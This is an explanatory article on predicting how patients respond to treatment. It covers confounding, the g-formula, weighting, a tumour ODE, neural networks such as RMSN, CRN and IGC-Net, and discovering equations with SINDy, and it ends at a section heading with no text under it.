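# Interpretable equations and black-box neural networks for modelling treatment response

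## What is treatment response, and why is it harder to predict than an ordinary outcome?

A treatment-response model predicts how a patient would fare under different treatments, including ones the patient never receives. Researchers build these models to choose between chemotherapy schedules, set drug doses and find out which patients a drug helps. Some are short equations that a person can read. Others are neural networks, which can fit almost any pattern in the data but contain too many numbers for anyone to follow what they compute. For both kinds, treatment response is harder to predict than an ordinary outcome because the data never show how a patient would have fared under the treatments they didn't receive.

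Doctors treating a patient with lung cancer that surgeons cannot remove could give chemotherapy first and start radiotherapy on day 50, or start both on day 1. Geng, Paganetti and Grassberger (2017), in *Prediction of Treatment Response for Combined Chemo- and Radiation Therapy*, simulated one such patient under each schedule. When radiotherapy was delayed, the tumour shrank and then grew back. When both treatments started together, the number of surviving tumour cells fell below one, which is their model's criterion for tumour control. A simulation can run the same patient under both schedules, but a real patient gets only one, so nobody can observe what the other would have done to that tumour.

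### Potential outcomes and treatment effects

Statisticians describe this situation with potential outcomes. A potential outcome is the result a patient would have under a given treatment, whether or not the patient gets it. If doctors can only give or withhold one treatment, each patient has two potential outcomes: Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without. The treatment effect for that patient is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). One of the two outcomes eventually turns up in the medical record. The other is the counterfactual outcome, and it never does. (Usage varies: Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, apply the word "counterfactual" to both.)

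Since individual effects cannot be determined, modellers usually estimate the conditional average treatment effect (CATE), which is the average effect among patients who share the same recorded characteristics. It is written E[Y(1) − Y(0) | L = l], where E means "the average of" and l is a particular set of characteristics, such as age, cancer stage and tumour size. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) describes it as the average gain or loss from changing the treatment in that sub-population. Two patients with identical records have the same CATE even if the drug would save one and harm the other.

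Cancer care also involves more than one decision. A treatment plan is a sequence of treatments over future time steps, a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, and Y(a₁, …, aₙ) is the outcome the patient would have at the end of it. If doctors can give or withhold chemotherapy and radiotherapy separately each day, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible plans for five days, but the patient's record contains the outcome of only one.

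In an ordinary prediction problem, such as scoring people for their risk of diabetes, the modeller can check the scores by waiting to see who develops the disease. Feuerriegel, Frauen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes* that such a score identifies people at high risk but not the best treatment for them. Predictions of how much an antidiabetic drug would change each person's risk can't be checked in the same way, because the data don't contain the true change. A variable that predicts an outcome well can also be useless as a guide to action. Hernán and Robins give the example of a past hospital stay, which may help to predict heart failure, although nobody would propose refusing hospital admission as a way to prevent it.

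### How a helpful drug comes to look harmful

The obvious way around the missing outcomes is to compare patients who got the treatment with patients who didn't. This works if the two groups are alike. They often aren't, because doctors treat sicker patients more readily. Here is an invented example with 200 patients, half of them severely ill:

| Patients | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
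| Severe, received the drug | 80 | 32 | 40% |
| Severe, no drug | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Mild, received the drug | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Mild, no drug | 80 | 8 | 10% |

The drug lowers the death rate in both groups. But in the two groups combined, 33 of the 100 patients who received it died, compared with 18 of the 100 who did not receive it. The drug seems to add 15 percentage points to the risk of death only because most of its recipients were sicker to begin with. This distortion is called confounding, and it arises when the same factors influence both who gets a treatment and how they fare.

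If severity is the only such factor, we can correct for it by comparing treated and untreated patients of the same severity. The CATE is then −10 points for severe illness and −5 for mild. Half the patients are in each group, so the average effect is −7.5 points. A randomised trial could estimate this average without grouping patients by severity, because assigning treatment by coin flip puts about as many severe patients in one arm as in the other.

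In this example, severity influences both who gets the drug and how much the drug helps. A variable can do one without the other. *Splitting the Difference* (Ihlo and Behr, 2026) shows this with a table of six imaginary patients. The treatment does nothing for any of them, yet the raw comparison gives an effect of one third because patients with higher outcomes received it more often. Sorting the patients by one of their two features brings the estimate to zero, the correct value. Sorting them by the other gives an apparent effect of one half in four patients and none in the remaining two, so that feature seems to predict who benefits. A variable may therefore appear in a treatment-response model only because it corrects for who got treated, or may seem to predict benefit when nobody benefits.

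### When treatment changes who gets treated next

When patients receive a sequence of treatments, sorting them by their condition at the start is no longer enough. Each treatment changes the patient's condition, and the new condition influences the next treatment. For example, a doctor has less reason to irradiate a tumour again if radiotherapy has already shrunk it. Epidemiologists call this loop treatment-confounder feedback, and the distortion caused by confounders that change over time is called time-varying confounding. The review *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) treats it as the central methodological problem in predicting outcomes under treatment over time.

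The way doctors decide who gets a drug can distort its apparent effect, as happened with the early HIV drug zidovudine. Doctors looked at a patient's CD4 count, a measure of immune cells in the blood, when deciding whether to start the drug, and the drug in turn affected later counts. Hernán, Brumback and Robins (2000), in *Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine*, analysed 2,178 HIV-positive men, of whom 1,296 started zidovudine and 750 died during follow-up. In the raw data, men on the drug died at 3.6 times the rate of men off it. Adjusting for CD4 count and other characteristics at the start of follow-up reduced the ratio to 2.3. The researchers then weighted each man's months of follow-up, giving more weight to men whose treatment was unlikely given their health up to that point. The ratio fell to 0.7, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 1.0, so the drug probably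 reduced mortality.

An ordinary comparison can still be biased after adjusting for the latest CD4 count. Hernán and Robins show this with a hypothetical trial of 32,000 people. A coin flip decides treatment in month 0. In month 1, 40% of people with a high CD4 count and 80% of people with a low count get treatment. By construction, the treatment has no effect on the final health score. Yet people who received it in both months score 13.3 points lower on average than people who received it in neither. Comparing only people with the same CD4 count in month 1 still leaves a gap of 8 points, in both the high-count and low-count groups.

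The remaining gap comes from holding CD4 count fixed even though early treatment raises it. People whose counts are low despite treatment therefore tend to have weaker immune systems than people whose counts are low without it, so the analysis compares sicker treated people with healthier untreated ones.

The correct calculation, called the g-formula, accounts for how month-0 treatment changes the count. After treatment in month 0, half the people have high counts and go on to score 76, and half have low counts and score 44, which averages to 60. Without treatment in month 0, a quarter have high counts and score 84, and three quarters have low counts and score 52, which also averages to 60. Once the count is known, the scores don't depend on month-1 treatment, so "always treat" and "never treat" correctly come out equal.

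Some recent papers use the wrong formula for the expected outcome under a treatment plan. In *ODE Discovery for Longitudinal Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Inference*, Kacprzyk, Holt and colleagues (2024) equate it with the average outcome among patients who had the same history and then happened to follow that plan. They add that most work in the area uses this equality. In *OrthoGen*, Garriga, Melnychuk and colleagues (2026) correctly state that it generally fails for plans of more than one step. In the HIV trial, people who happened to receive treatment in both months average 54.7, while the true figure for "always treat" is 60. The equality holds for a single next treatment, or when later treatment decisions don't depend on how the patient is doing, which is rare in clinics.

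### Three assumptions

Getting from recorded outcomes to potential outcomes takes three assumptions:

- Consistency: the outcome in a patient's record is the potential outcome under the treatment that patient received.
- Overlap: every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each treatment.
- No unmeasured confounding: the data include every factor that influences both who gets a treatment and how they fare.

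All three assumptions have to hold at every step of a treatment plan. An ideal randomised trial satisfies them by design, but Hernán and Robins call them "often heroic" when the data come from hospital records.

Some of these assumptions are easier to check than others. Consistency requires a well-defined treatment, so an analyst can see a problem if the records lump several radiation doses together as "radiotherapy". An analyst can also look for gaps in overlap. If every severely ill patient in the example above had received the drug, the second row of the table would be empty. But no data set can confirm that there is no unmeasured confounding. If doctors responded to something nobody wrote down, such as how frail a patient looked, the estimate could even have the wrong sign, and an analyst couldn't tell from the records.

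Feuerriegel and colleagues stress that modelling treatment response requires assumptions whatever the method, though Kacprzyk and colleagues argue that a correct equation can make up for missing overlap.

### A tumour equation, worked for one day

The lung-cancer model of Geng and colleagues has become a standard example in this field, and other researchers now use it as a simulator for testing models. At its centre is an ordinary differential equation (ODE), a rule that gives the rate at which a quantity changes from its present state. Written for tumour volume x, it reads:

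dx/dt = (ρ log(K/x) − chemotherapy term − radiotherapy term) × x

The left side is the rate of change of the tumour's volume. On the right, ρ (rho) sets how fast the tumour grows. K is the volume at which growth would stop, because log(K/x) falls to zero as x approaches K. Growth relative to size therefore slows as the tumour gets larger, a pattern known as Gompertz growth. The chemotherapy term is proportional to the drug concentration in the body, which halves every 24 hours. The radiotherapy term is αd + βd², where d is the radiation dose and α and β describe how sensitive the tumour cells are. Everything inside the bracket multiplies x, so each treatment removes a fraction of the tumour rather than a fixed amount.

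If x is 100 cubic centimetres, K is 1,000, ρ is 0.01 and there is no chemotherapy, the growth term is 0.01 × ln(1,000/100), or about 0.023. If that rate stays fixed for a day, the untreated tumour gains about 2.3 cubic centimetres. A radiotherapy term of 0.06 changes the bracket to 0.023 − 0.06 = −0.037, so the tumour loses about 3.7 cubic centimetres instead. These are two potential outcomes for the same tumour, and the treatment effect is the difference between them.

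| Starting volume | Change untreated | Change with radiotherapy | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cm³ | +2.3 | −3.7 | −6.0 |
| 10 cm³ | +0.46 | −0.14 | −0.60 |

For the tumour of 10 cubic centimetres, log(K/x) is 4.6, so it grows twice as fast for its size as the larger one. The same dose has one-tenth the effect in cubic centimetres, but the same effect as a fraction of tumour size. Like severity among the 200 patients, tumour size changes the effect of treatment, and it also confounds the comparison wherever doctors treat larger tumours more often.

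The numbers here keep the arithmetic simple but understate the effect of radiation. Geng and colleagues estimated a median α of 0.16 per gray, the unit of radiation dose, and set β at a tenth of α. A standard dose of 2 gray then gives a radiotherapy term of about 0.38, enough to kill roughly a third of the tumour cells.

Patients also differ in ρ and α, and scans don't show either value. A model could calculate a patient's own treatment effect if it had that patient's α, but a model given only tumour size and cancer stage has to average over the values of α found in patients with that size and stage, which gives a CATE.

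Over several days, the equation links each treatment to the ones after it. If the 100-cubic-centimetre tumour is irradiated on the first day, it shrinks to 96.3 cubic centimetres, then grows by 2.25 on the second day if left alone. Relative to its size, it grows slightly faster than before because it is now further below K. This acceleration adds up over weeks, which is how Geng and colleagues explain the difference between the two schedules for the patient at the start. Spreading the treatment out gave the tumour time to regrow, and in their simulation the shorter schedule did better without any special interaction between drug and radiation.

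### Readable, explained, mechanistic

Arguments about equations and networks tend to run three properties together under the word "interpretable".

In the narrow sense, a model is interpretable if a person can follow its computation from the inputs to the prediction. Slides by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, Rudin (2021), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, put this in terms of constraints: an interpretable model obeys restrictions, suited to its field, that make its computations easier to understand. The tumour equation passes easily, since anyone with a calculator can redo the worked day. The opposite is a black box. People can see what goes into it and what comes out but cannot follow the steps between. (Rudin also counts formulas that a company keeps secret.)

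An explained model remains a black box, and a separate procedure describes its behaviour after training, for instance by ranking the patient characteristics that most affect its predictions. Such a post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model. Rudin centred her objection on this problem in a 2020 talk under the same title, arguing that an interpretable model comes with an explanation that is faithful to what the model computes, while explanations of black boxes are unreliable and can mislead.

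The remaining property is whether a model is mechanistic, meaning that its terms stand for known biological or physical processes in the patient's body, such as cell growth or cell death from radiation. The terms can match those processes more or less closely. Geng and colleagues arrived at a K equivalent to a tumour 30 centimetres across, but they warn that this value describes how growth slows and is not a realistic size limit. They expect that other growth laws of similar shape would have done about as well. They describe a rival radiotherapy model, which accounts for oxygen in the tumour, as more mechanistic than their own but with more parameters.

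They tested the mechanism by fitting the chemotherapy term to trial patients who received the treatments in sequence, then predicting the gain from giving the treatments together. They predicted that survival would rise by 6.6 percentage points at three years and 6.2 at five, while the trial had found gains of 5.3 and 4.5. This is decent evidence about population averages, but it doesn't check the forecast for any single patient, and a different growth law might have passed the same test.

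A readable model can still be wrong about the mechanism or the treatment. The equation "risk of death = 18% + 15% × drug" is easy to read and exactly reproduces the two overall death rates in the table of 200 patients, but it shows the drug raising the risk of death when the drug actually lowers it. Kacprzyk and colleagues searched simulated tumour data for a short equation, using building blocks that did not include a logarithm. The result was readable, but without a logarithm it could not match the true equation, whatever numbers the search chose. Statisticians call a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the true process.

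The reverse combination is also possible, since a neural network can include part of the mechanism and still be unreadable. In *Beyond Low Error*, Zmysłowski, Turner and Dubrawski (2026) built a neural network around the facts that tumour volume changes by multiplication and that a dose cannot affect the days before it.

An equation is short enough to read because it allows only a narrow range of relationships between treatment and outcome. If the true relationship is outside that range, more data will not fix the error. A neural network allows a much wider range, so it can pick up patterns that no one thought to specify, but it needs many more patients to do so. Where the records contain few similar patients who received the proposed treatment, it can also make errors that nobody will spot by inspecting it. Feuerriegel and colleagues accordingly favour simple models for small samples and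 flexible ones for large samples. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off, partly because people can find and repair faults in a model they understand. Finding faults is harder in treatment response than almost anywhere else, because every patient's record lacks the counterfactual outcomes that would show whether the modeller, who must decide in advance how flexible to make the model, chose well.

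## How do neural networks predict the outcome of a treatment a patient did not receive?

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations containing thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer compares the network's predictions with recorded outcomes and gradually changes the parameters to reduce the error. The training records include outcomes only for the treatments that patients received. To get a counterfactual prediction, a modeller gives the trained network a patient's history with a treatment plan the patient did not receive.

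It is easy to give a network a different treatment plan, but confounding in the training records can make its prediction wrong. Four networks from 2018 to 2022 started the field and introduced the main ways of dealing with this problem: the Recurrent Marginal Structural Network (RMSN), the Counterfactual Recurrent Network (CRN), G-Net and the Causal Transformer. Later work found serious weaknesses in all four, but newer networks still reuse their parts, and researchers still compare new methods with them.

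### From a patient's history to a forecast

In *Forecasting Treatment Responses Over Time Using Recurrent Marginal Structural Networks*, Lim, Alaa and van der Schaar (2018) introduced RMSN, which was, to their knowledge, the first deep-learning method for treatment effects over time. RMSN's architecture has become standard.

Suppose a patient with lung cancer has 20 days of records. The network's encoder processes the records one day at a time. It combines each day's measurements and treatment with the vector (a list of numbers) it calculated for the previous day, and produces a new vector. The vector for day 20 is the network's summary of the patient's recorded history.

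A decoder takes this vector and the proposed plan as input. For each planned treatment, it updates the vector and converts it into a predicted tumour volume. To compare five days of radiotherapy with five days of rest, the modeller runs the decoder once for each plan, starting from the same vector.

RMSN's decoder receives only the planned treatments, so it doesn't need to forecast the patient's other measurements. CRN's decoder also receives its own prediction from the previous step. The Causal Transformer replaces the day-by-day processing with attention, a calculation also used in language models, which relates all the days in the record to one another directly.

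Trained only to match recorded outcomes, this pipeline estimates the average outcome among patients who happened to follow the plan, which is the wrong quantity for plans of more than one step. Poor overlap is a problem even for a single step. If doctors almost always irradiate large tumours, the network has few untreated large tumours to learn from.

### Weighting the patients

RMSN takes its correction from marginal structural models, the method that Hernán and colleagues used to estimate the effect of zidovudine. Each patient gets a weight, and patients with large weights count for more in training. The stabilised weight is a product over the steps of the plan:

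SW = ∏ₙ f(Aₙ | earlier treatments) / f(Aₙ | full history)

Aₙ is the treatment the patient received at step n, and f is the probability of receiving it. The probability in the denominator is based on everything in the record up to that point, while the one in the numerator is based only on the earlier treatments. If a patient's treatment was unlikely given their health, the denominator is small and the weight is therefore large.

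Hernán and Robins's hypothetical HIV trial illustrates the formula. Of the 16,000 people treated in month 0, half then had high CD4 counts. In month 1, doctors treated 40% of those with high counts and 80% of those with low counts, or 60% overall. Treatment in month 0 was assigned by coin flip, which contributes a factor of 0.5/0.5 = 1 to every weight, so the weights depend only on month 1.

| CD4 count in month 1 | People treated in both months | Weight | Weighted number | Final score |
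|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3,200 | 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 | 4,800 | 76 |
| Low | 6,400 | 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 | 4,800 | 44 |

The raw average of the 9,600 people is 54.7 because people with low counts outnumber the rest two to one. Weighting makes the two groups the same size, as they would have been if everyone had received treatment in month 1, and raises the average to 60, the correct figure for "always treat". Without the numerator, the weights would be 5 and 2.5. The average would be the same here, but when plans are long, larger and more uneven weights let a few patients dominate the estimate.

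In practice nobody knows the probabilities, so the modeller has to estimate them. Classical marginal structural models use logistic regression, a simple formula that converts a weighted sum of patient characteristics into a probability. RMSN uses separate recurrent networks instead. Lim and colleagues trained these networks first, then the encoder on weighted errors in its one-step-ahead predictions, and finally the decoder on longer treatment plans.

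RMSN was tested on patients simulated with the tumour equation of Geng and colleagues. In the simulation, a number, γ (gamma), sets how strongly tumour size affects treatment. At γ = 0, the daily chance of radiotherapy is 50% whatever the tumour's size. At γ = 1, it is 43% for a tumour whose diameter averaged 3 centimetres over the past 15 days and 57% for one that averaged 10 centimetres. At γ = 10, these chances are 6% and 94%.

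Lim and colleagues trained the models on 10,000 simulated patients at γ = 10, then predicted outcomes for patients whose treatment was decided by a coin flip. RMSN's error for predictions five days ahead was 1.14% of the largest possible tumour volume, compared with 5.84% for a linear marginal structural model. For predictions one day ahead, estimating the probabilities with networks rather than logistic regression cut the error by 79%.

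Weighting becomes less reliable as plans get longer, because the weights' denominators are multiplied together across time steps. At γ = 10, a patient whose tumour stays around 10 centimetres across would go five days without radiotherapy about once in a million times. One such patient in the records could dominate the estimate, and weighting can't help if there are none. Lim and colleagues replaced the most extreme 1% of weights at each end with less extreme values, which makes the estimate more stable but leaves some of the confounding in place.

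### Hiding the treatment from the vector

*Estimating Counterfactual Treatment Outcomes over Time Through Adversarially Balanced Representations* (Bica, Jordon and colleagues, 2020) introduces CRN, which is designed to avoid these weights. CRN attaches two small networks to the encoder's vector, one to predict the patient's outcome and one to predict which treatment the patient received. Training improves both, but it also changes the encoder so that its vector becomes less useful to the treatment predictor. If this works, the vectors of patients who received chemotherapy look just like those of patients who didn't. Researchers call this a balanced representation.

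The Causal Transformer, described in *Causal Transformer for Estimating Counterfactual Outcomes* (2022), is trained with the same two aims. Training pushes the treatment predictor towards giving every treatment the same probability.

Bica and colleagues argued that balancing, which breaks the link between history and treatment, removes the bias as weighting does. But balancing also takes information out of each patient's record, and some of that information may be needed to predict the outcome. Weighting leaves the record intact and changes only how much the patient counts.

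Among the 200 patients from the first section, the severely ill received the drug more often, so any vector that contains information about severity also helps predict who received it. If severity is the only recorded variable, a perfectly balanced vector must be the same for all 200 patients. The network would then predict a death rate of 33% with the drug and 18% without it, which is the confounded comparison that the method was supposed to correct.

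In practice, training does not reach perfect balance because the vector also has to predict the outcome, so it keeps some of the information that perfect balance would remove. Still, Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2024), in *IGC-Net for conditional average potential outcome estimation over time*, are right to reject balancing as a correction for confounding. They point out that its inventors meant it to reduce the variance of estimates from limited data, and that it can add confounding bias. They also note that CRN and the Causal Transformer target the wrong quantity for treatment plans with several steps, so no amount of data would remove the error.

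### What happened when researchers removed balancing

In *An Empirical Examination of Balancing Strategy for Counterfactual Estimation on Time Series*, Huang, Meng and colleagues (2024) trained CRN and the Causal Transformer with and without balancing and compared their predictions of counterfactual outcomes. One set of tests used simulated tumours. Another used vital signs from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, with simulated treatments and outcomes so that the true outcomes were known. The table gives the average error over repeated runs for predictions five steps ahead in the tumour tests and six steps ahead in the intensive-care tests.

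| Test | Causal Transformer, balanced | Causal Transformer, unbalanced | CRN, balanced | CRN, unbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, γ = 1 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Tumours, γ = 3 | 1.04 | 0.97 | 1.69 | 0.96 |
| Tumours, γ = 10 | 7.49 | 5.08 | 7.33 | 7.73 |
| Intensive care | 0.79 | 0.75 | 1.13 | 1.01 |

The unbalanced network had the lower average error in 26 of 30 comparisons on tumours, across one to five steps and the three values of γ. It also had the lower average error in all 12 comparisons on intensive-care data. Many of the gaps are small, and at γ = 10 the results varied so much between runs that the differences could be chance. The experiment shows no sign of the benefit that balancing was added to provide, though it doesn't prove that balancing is harmful everywhere.

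Huang and colleagues found that balancing made predictions five steps ahead less accurate when doctors' habits changed between training and use, which is when it should help most. They trained the models at γ = 10 and predicted at γ = 1. Balancing raised the average error from 1.26 to 3.60 for the Causal Transformer and from 1.63 to 2.13 for CRN.

They also tested directly for lost information by training another network to reconstruct patients' original measurements from the Causal Transformer's vectors. At γ = 10, reconstruction from unbalanced vectors improved steadily with training, while reconstruction from balanced vectors never stabilised, so balancing had discarded useful information. It had also failed to achieve balance, since in plots the balanced vectors did not separate the treatment groups noticeably less than the unbalanced ones did.

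Under strong confounding (γ = 10), the linear marginal structural model, an older and much simpler method, had the lowest error of the nine methods from the second step to the fifth, although it had the highest error at γ = 1 and γ = 3.

Networks still need to account for confounding, because an unbalanced network estimates the wrong quantity for longer treatment plans. This error is probably small in the tumour simulator, where treatment depends on tumour size averaged over 15 days and one unexpected day barely changes the average. It could be larger in a hospital, where a patient who worsens overnight may be given a different treatment the next morning.

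### Simulating the patient forward

The g-formula from the first section gives the correct quantity without any weights. For a plan of two treatments, a₀ and a₁, it reads:

E[Y(a₀, a₁) | H] = Σₓ E[Y | H, a₀, x, a₁] × P(x | H, a₀)

H is the patient's history and x is the patient's condition after the first treatment. In the HIV trial, x is the CD4 count in month 1. The formula averages the predicted outcome over every possible value of x, weighting each by how likely it is under the plan.

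G-Net, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2021, simulates how a patient would respond to a treatment plan they did not receive. It learns how a patient's measurements tend to change after each treatment. To evaluate a plan, it draws a possible set of measurements for the next step, applies the next planned treatment, and repeats these two steps until the plan ends. It runs this simulation many times and averages the final outcomes.

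G-Net's weakness is that it has to learn the joint distribution of many values, including how they vary together. With 25 vital signs and one outcome, a forecast six steps ahead involves 130 intermediate values. According to HospiMedica's *Deep-Learning Technique Predicts Clinical Treatment Outcomes*, a trade-press report, G-Net beat RMSN and CRN in its developers' tests on simulated tumours. Huang and colleagues found G-Net more accurate than CRN at γ = 10 but less accurate at γ = 1.

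IGC-Net, the network of Hess and colleagues, estimates the same quantity by working backwards from the final outcome. In the HIV trial, it would first learn to predict the final score from the month-1 count, the treatments and the earlier history. It would then take all 16,000 people treated in month 0 and replace each person's score with the one it predicts under treatment in month 1, whether or not that person received it. The predicted score is 76 for half of them and 44 for the other half. The network would then learn to predict these substitute scores from what doctors knew in month 0, which gives 60. IGC-Net repeats both stages throughout training, so the substitute scores improve as the network does.

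This method avoids dividing by tiny numbers or simulating patients, because the network learns only averages. However, the published algorithm takes the treatment plan as an input to training, and the part of the network that makes the final prediction receives only the plan's first treatment. Comparing two plans that start with the same treatment therefore seems to require training the network separately for each.

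Hess and colleagues tested IGC-Net on simulated tumours two steps ahead, with γ from 10 to 20. It had the lowest error at every setting: 3.13 at γ = 10, where RMSN came next with 3.34, and 3.71 at γ = 20, where G-Net came next with 4.24. On intensive-care records with simulated outcomes, they trained each network on 3,000 patients and predicted six steps ahead:

| Network | How it handles confounding | Average error |
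|---|---|---|
| IGC-Net | g-formula, by working backwards | 0.48 |
| Causal Transformer | Balancing | 0.61 |
| CRN | Balancing | 0.75 |
| RMSN | Weighting | 1.00 |
| G-Net | g-formula, by simulation | 1.11 |

RMSN and G-Net are designed to estimate the correct quantity, but their predictions were less accurate than those of two networks that aren't. With this many vital signs, their estimates were apparently so noisy that a steadier estimate of the wrong quantity was closer to the true outcome. A valid correction therefore doesn't guarantee better predictions with data from a few thousand patients. But when Hess and colleagues trained IGC-Net's own transformer without the correction, its predictions were clearly worse, so the correction is worth making if a network can do it without adding much noise.

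### Irregular visits

The networks described so far assume that measurements and treatments happen at fixed intervals, such as once a day. In hospitals, staff monitor sicker patients more often and treat patients when they need it. The timing of care therefore contains information about the patient's health, and it can confound the comparison just as the choice of drug can.

Hess and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Stabilized Neural Prediction of Potential Outcomes in Continuous Time*, extended weighting to this case with a network called SCIP-Net. Its weights account for which treatment the patient received, how likely a treatment decision was at that moment, and how likely it was that no decision came earlier. One network estimates these probabilities from the patient's full history. Another estimates them from past treatments and their timing alone, which gives the numerator used to stabilise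 the weights. The encoder and decoder update their vectors in continuous time rather than in daily or hourly steps.

On intensive-care data with simulated outcomes, SCIP-Net's error two hours ahead was 0.63, compared with 0.78 for the best earlier network. Three hours ahead, the errors were 1.09 and 1.24, although results varied by about 0.3 between runs. Errors for the four networks from 2018 to 2022 ranged from 1.26 to 1.44.

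Hess and Feuerriegel also trained a version of SCIP-Net without stabilised weights. Its error was 0.79 at two hours and 1.29 at three, no better than the best earlier network at either point. Most of SCIP-Net's advantage in longer forecasts therefore came from stabilising the weights.

### Training once, on invented patients

All these networks must be trained again for each hospital or disease, and many patient groups are too small for that. In *Causal Longitudinal Prior-Fitted Networks for Counterfactual Outcome Prediction*, Zare, Zare and colleagues (2026) trained a single network, CausalLongPFN, in advance and then kept its parameters fixed. They released it in June 2026.

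The network was trained on 2.56 million practice problems generated by a program, each from a randomly chosen set of causal rules. The problems contain no real patients or simulated diseases. In a typical problem, invented patients have hidden differences, treatments act with a delay or build up over time, and the patients' condition influences who gets treated. Because the rules are known, the program can rerun a patient under another treatment plan and give the network the true counterfactual outcome during training, which hospital records can never supply.

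A modeller gives CausalLongPFN the records of some patients from the new setting, along with one patient's history and a proposed treatment plan. The network infers from those records how treatment works in the new setting, much as a language model picks up a task from examples in a prompt. It predicts one step at a time and feeds each average prediction back in as if it were the next measurement. This is a shortcut compared with G-Net, which simulates many possible futures and averages them at the end.

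Zare and colleagues tested CausalLongPFN on simulated cancer, HIV and warfarin patients, where the counterfactual outcomes are known, and on real intensive-care records, where they could check only outcomes under the treatments patients received. They compared it with six methods trained separately for each setting. Averaged over the four settings, CausalLongPFN had the lowest error when predicting one step ahead (0.222), slightly below a marginal structural model (0.223) and RMSN (0.225). Five steps ahead, it came third with 0.389, behind RMSN at 0.350 and G-Net at 0.379.

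It compared least favourably with the other methods when predicting cancer five steps ahead, with an error of 0.385 against 0.246 for RMSN. It was also somewhat overconfident. For predictions one step ahead, ranges that should have contained 80% of outcomes contained 76% on average and 70% for cancer.

CausalLongPFN impressively matched methods that were trained for each setting, without any such training itself. However, the comparison favoured it, because the other methods had between 40 and 500 patients to train on, while Lim and colleagues had used 10,000 for RMSN. CausalLongPFN looks most useful for small groups of patients, provided their disease behaves something like the invented ones.

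Except for those from Huang and colleagues, these error figures come from the developers of the winning methods. Rankings also change from test to test. RMSN ranked first at five steps in the tests by Zare and colleagues, but last when Zmysłowski and colleagues re-tested thirteen published models on simulated tumours.

### What flexibility buys, and what the vector means

A modeller who uses these networks doesn't have to know how the disease works. The network can take in 25 vital signs at once and find combinations that matter. For example, a drug might help only when blood pressure is low and another drug has already failed. A modeller writing an equation would have to suspect that interaction first.

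Lim and colleagues' experiment shows that RMSN can predict treatment response without being given the form of the treatment's effect. They compared it with other models, including a statistical one that assumed treatment shifts a tumour's course by an amount unrelated to how the tumour was already growing. This assumption was false in the simulator, where treatment removes a fraction of the tumour. When treatment was assigned at random, the statistical model's error five days ahead was 4.08% of the largest possible volume, compared with 1.14% for RMSN. A modeller who knew that treatment removes a fraction of the tumour could have written the right equation, and might have needed far fewer than 10,000 patients.

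Flexibility also makes a network dependent on overlap. Kacprzyk and colleagues give the example of a truly linear relationship, where a fitted line can safely be extended to treatments that certain patients never received. A network has no such fixed form to extend, so where there are no records, its prediction depends on the shape that training happened to produce. Flexibility also cannot reveal a confounder that nobody recorded. ObsNODE, from Wendland, Freitag and Kschischo (2026), in *Observable Neural ODEs for Identifiable Causal Forecasting in Continuous Time*, can tolerate some hidden confounding, but only under further assumptions about the patient's underlying state.

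The vector holds everything the network has retained about the patient, but a doctor who doubts a prediction would find it hard to interpret. CausalLongPFN uses vectors of 256 numbers, and none of these numbers stands for tumour growth or sensitivity to radiation unless a modeller builds an equation into the network. Training scores only the predictions, so it doesn't push the network to store each medical fact in one place. A single number may mix age, blood pressure and last week's chemotherapy, and tumour size may be spread over dozens of numbers.

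The data don't uniquely determine the numbers in a recurrent network's vector. If a programmer swaps two positions in the vector, along with all the parameters connected to them, every prediction stays the same. Two training runs can therefore give similar forecasts from completely different vectors. Reconstruction tests like the one by Huang and colleagues can show that the vector contains information about tumour size, but not how the decoder uses it.

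A reader can compare a patient's radiation sensitivity, α, in the tumour equation with the median that Geng and colleagues estimated. If it is ten times higher, something is probably wrong. A reader can't check a single number in a network's vector this way, because it has no unit and no normal range.

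## How is a closed-form equation of treatment response found in data, and what does it assume?

Geng and colleagues wrote their tumour equation by hand, using existing knowledge of tumour growth, chemotherapy and radiation. ODE discovery automates part of this work by searching for a short ODE that reproduces the changes in patients' recorded conditions. The result is a closed-form equation, which is a finite expression built from variables, constants, arithmetic and a few standard functions such as logarithms. The modeller usually still decides which expressions the computer may use, so the method works best when the modeller can guess which ones the equation needs.

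### Picking a few terms from a list

*Discovering governing equations from data* (Brunton, Proctor and Kutz, 2015) introduced SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), one of the most widely used methods. It assumes that only a few terms govern how a system changes.

The computer first estimates how fast each quantity was changing at the time of each measurement. The modeller supplies a list of candidate terms, called a library, which might contain a constant, x, x² and log x. Regression then looks for the multipliers, written ξ (xi), that make the sum of the terms match the estimated rates:

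dx/dt ≈ ξ₁ + ξ₂x + ξ₃x² + ξ₄ log x

SINDy deletes terms whose multipliers are close to zero, refits the remaining terms, and repeats this until there are no more terms to delete. "Sparse" means that most of the multipliers end up at zero.

Suppose a drug leaves the blood at a rate of 0.3 per day, so the true equation is dx/dt = −0.3x, where x is the drug's concentration in milligrams per litre. A patient's daily measurements are 10, 7.41 and 5.49, so the level falls by 2.59 on the first day and by 1.92 on the second. If we take these falls as the rates at the start of each day, regression on a constant and x gives dx/dt = −0.003 − 0.259x. The constant is close enough to zero to delete, which leaves dx/dt = −0.26x.

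This equation has the right form, but its decay rate is too low. The drug leaves fastest at the start of each day, when the level is highest, so the fall over a whole day understates the starting rate. Six days after the dose, the equation predicts a level of 2.1, but the true level is 1.65.

Ideally modellers would measure rates of change directly, but they often have to estimate them, as *Convergence of weak-SINDy Surrogate Models* (2022) points out. A better formula for estimating them takes half the fall across both days as the rate at the middle measurement, which gives 0.304. Measuring every hour also helps if the measurements are exact, since the crude method then gives 0.298. But the level falls by only 0.12 in the first hour, so an error of 0.1 in one measurement could almost double the estimated rate or reduce it nearly to zero.

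### Comparing totals instead of rates

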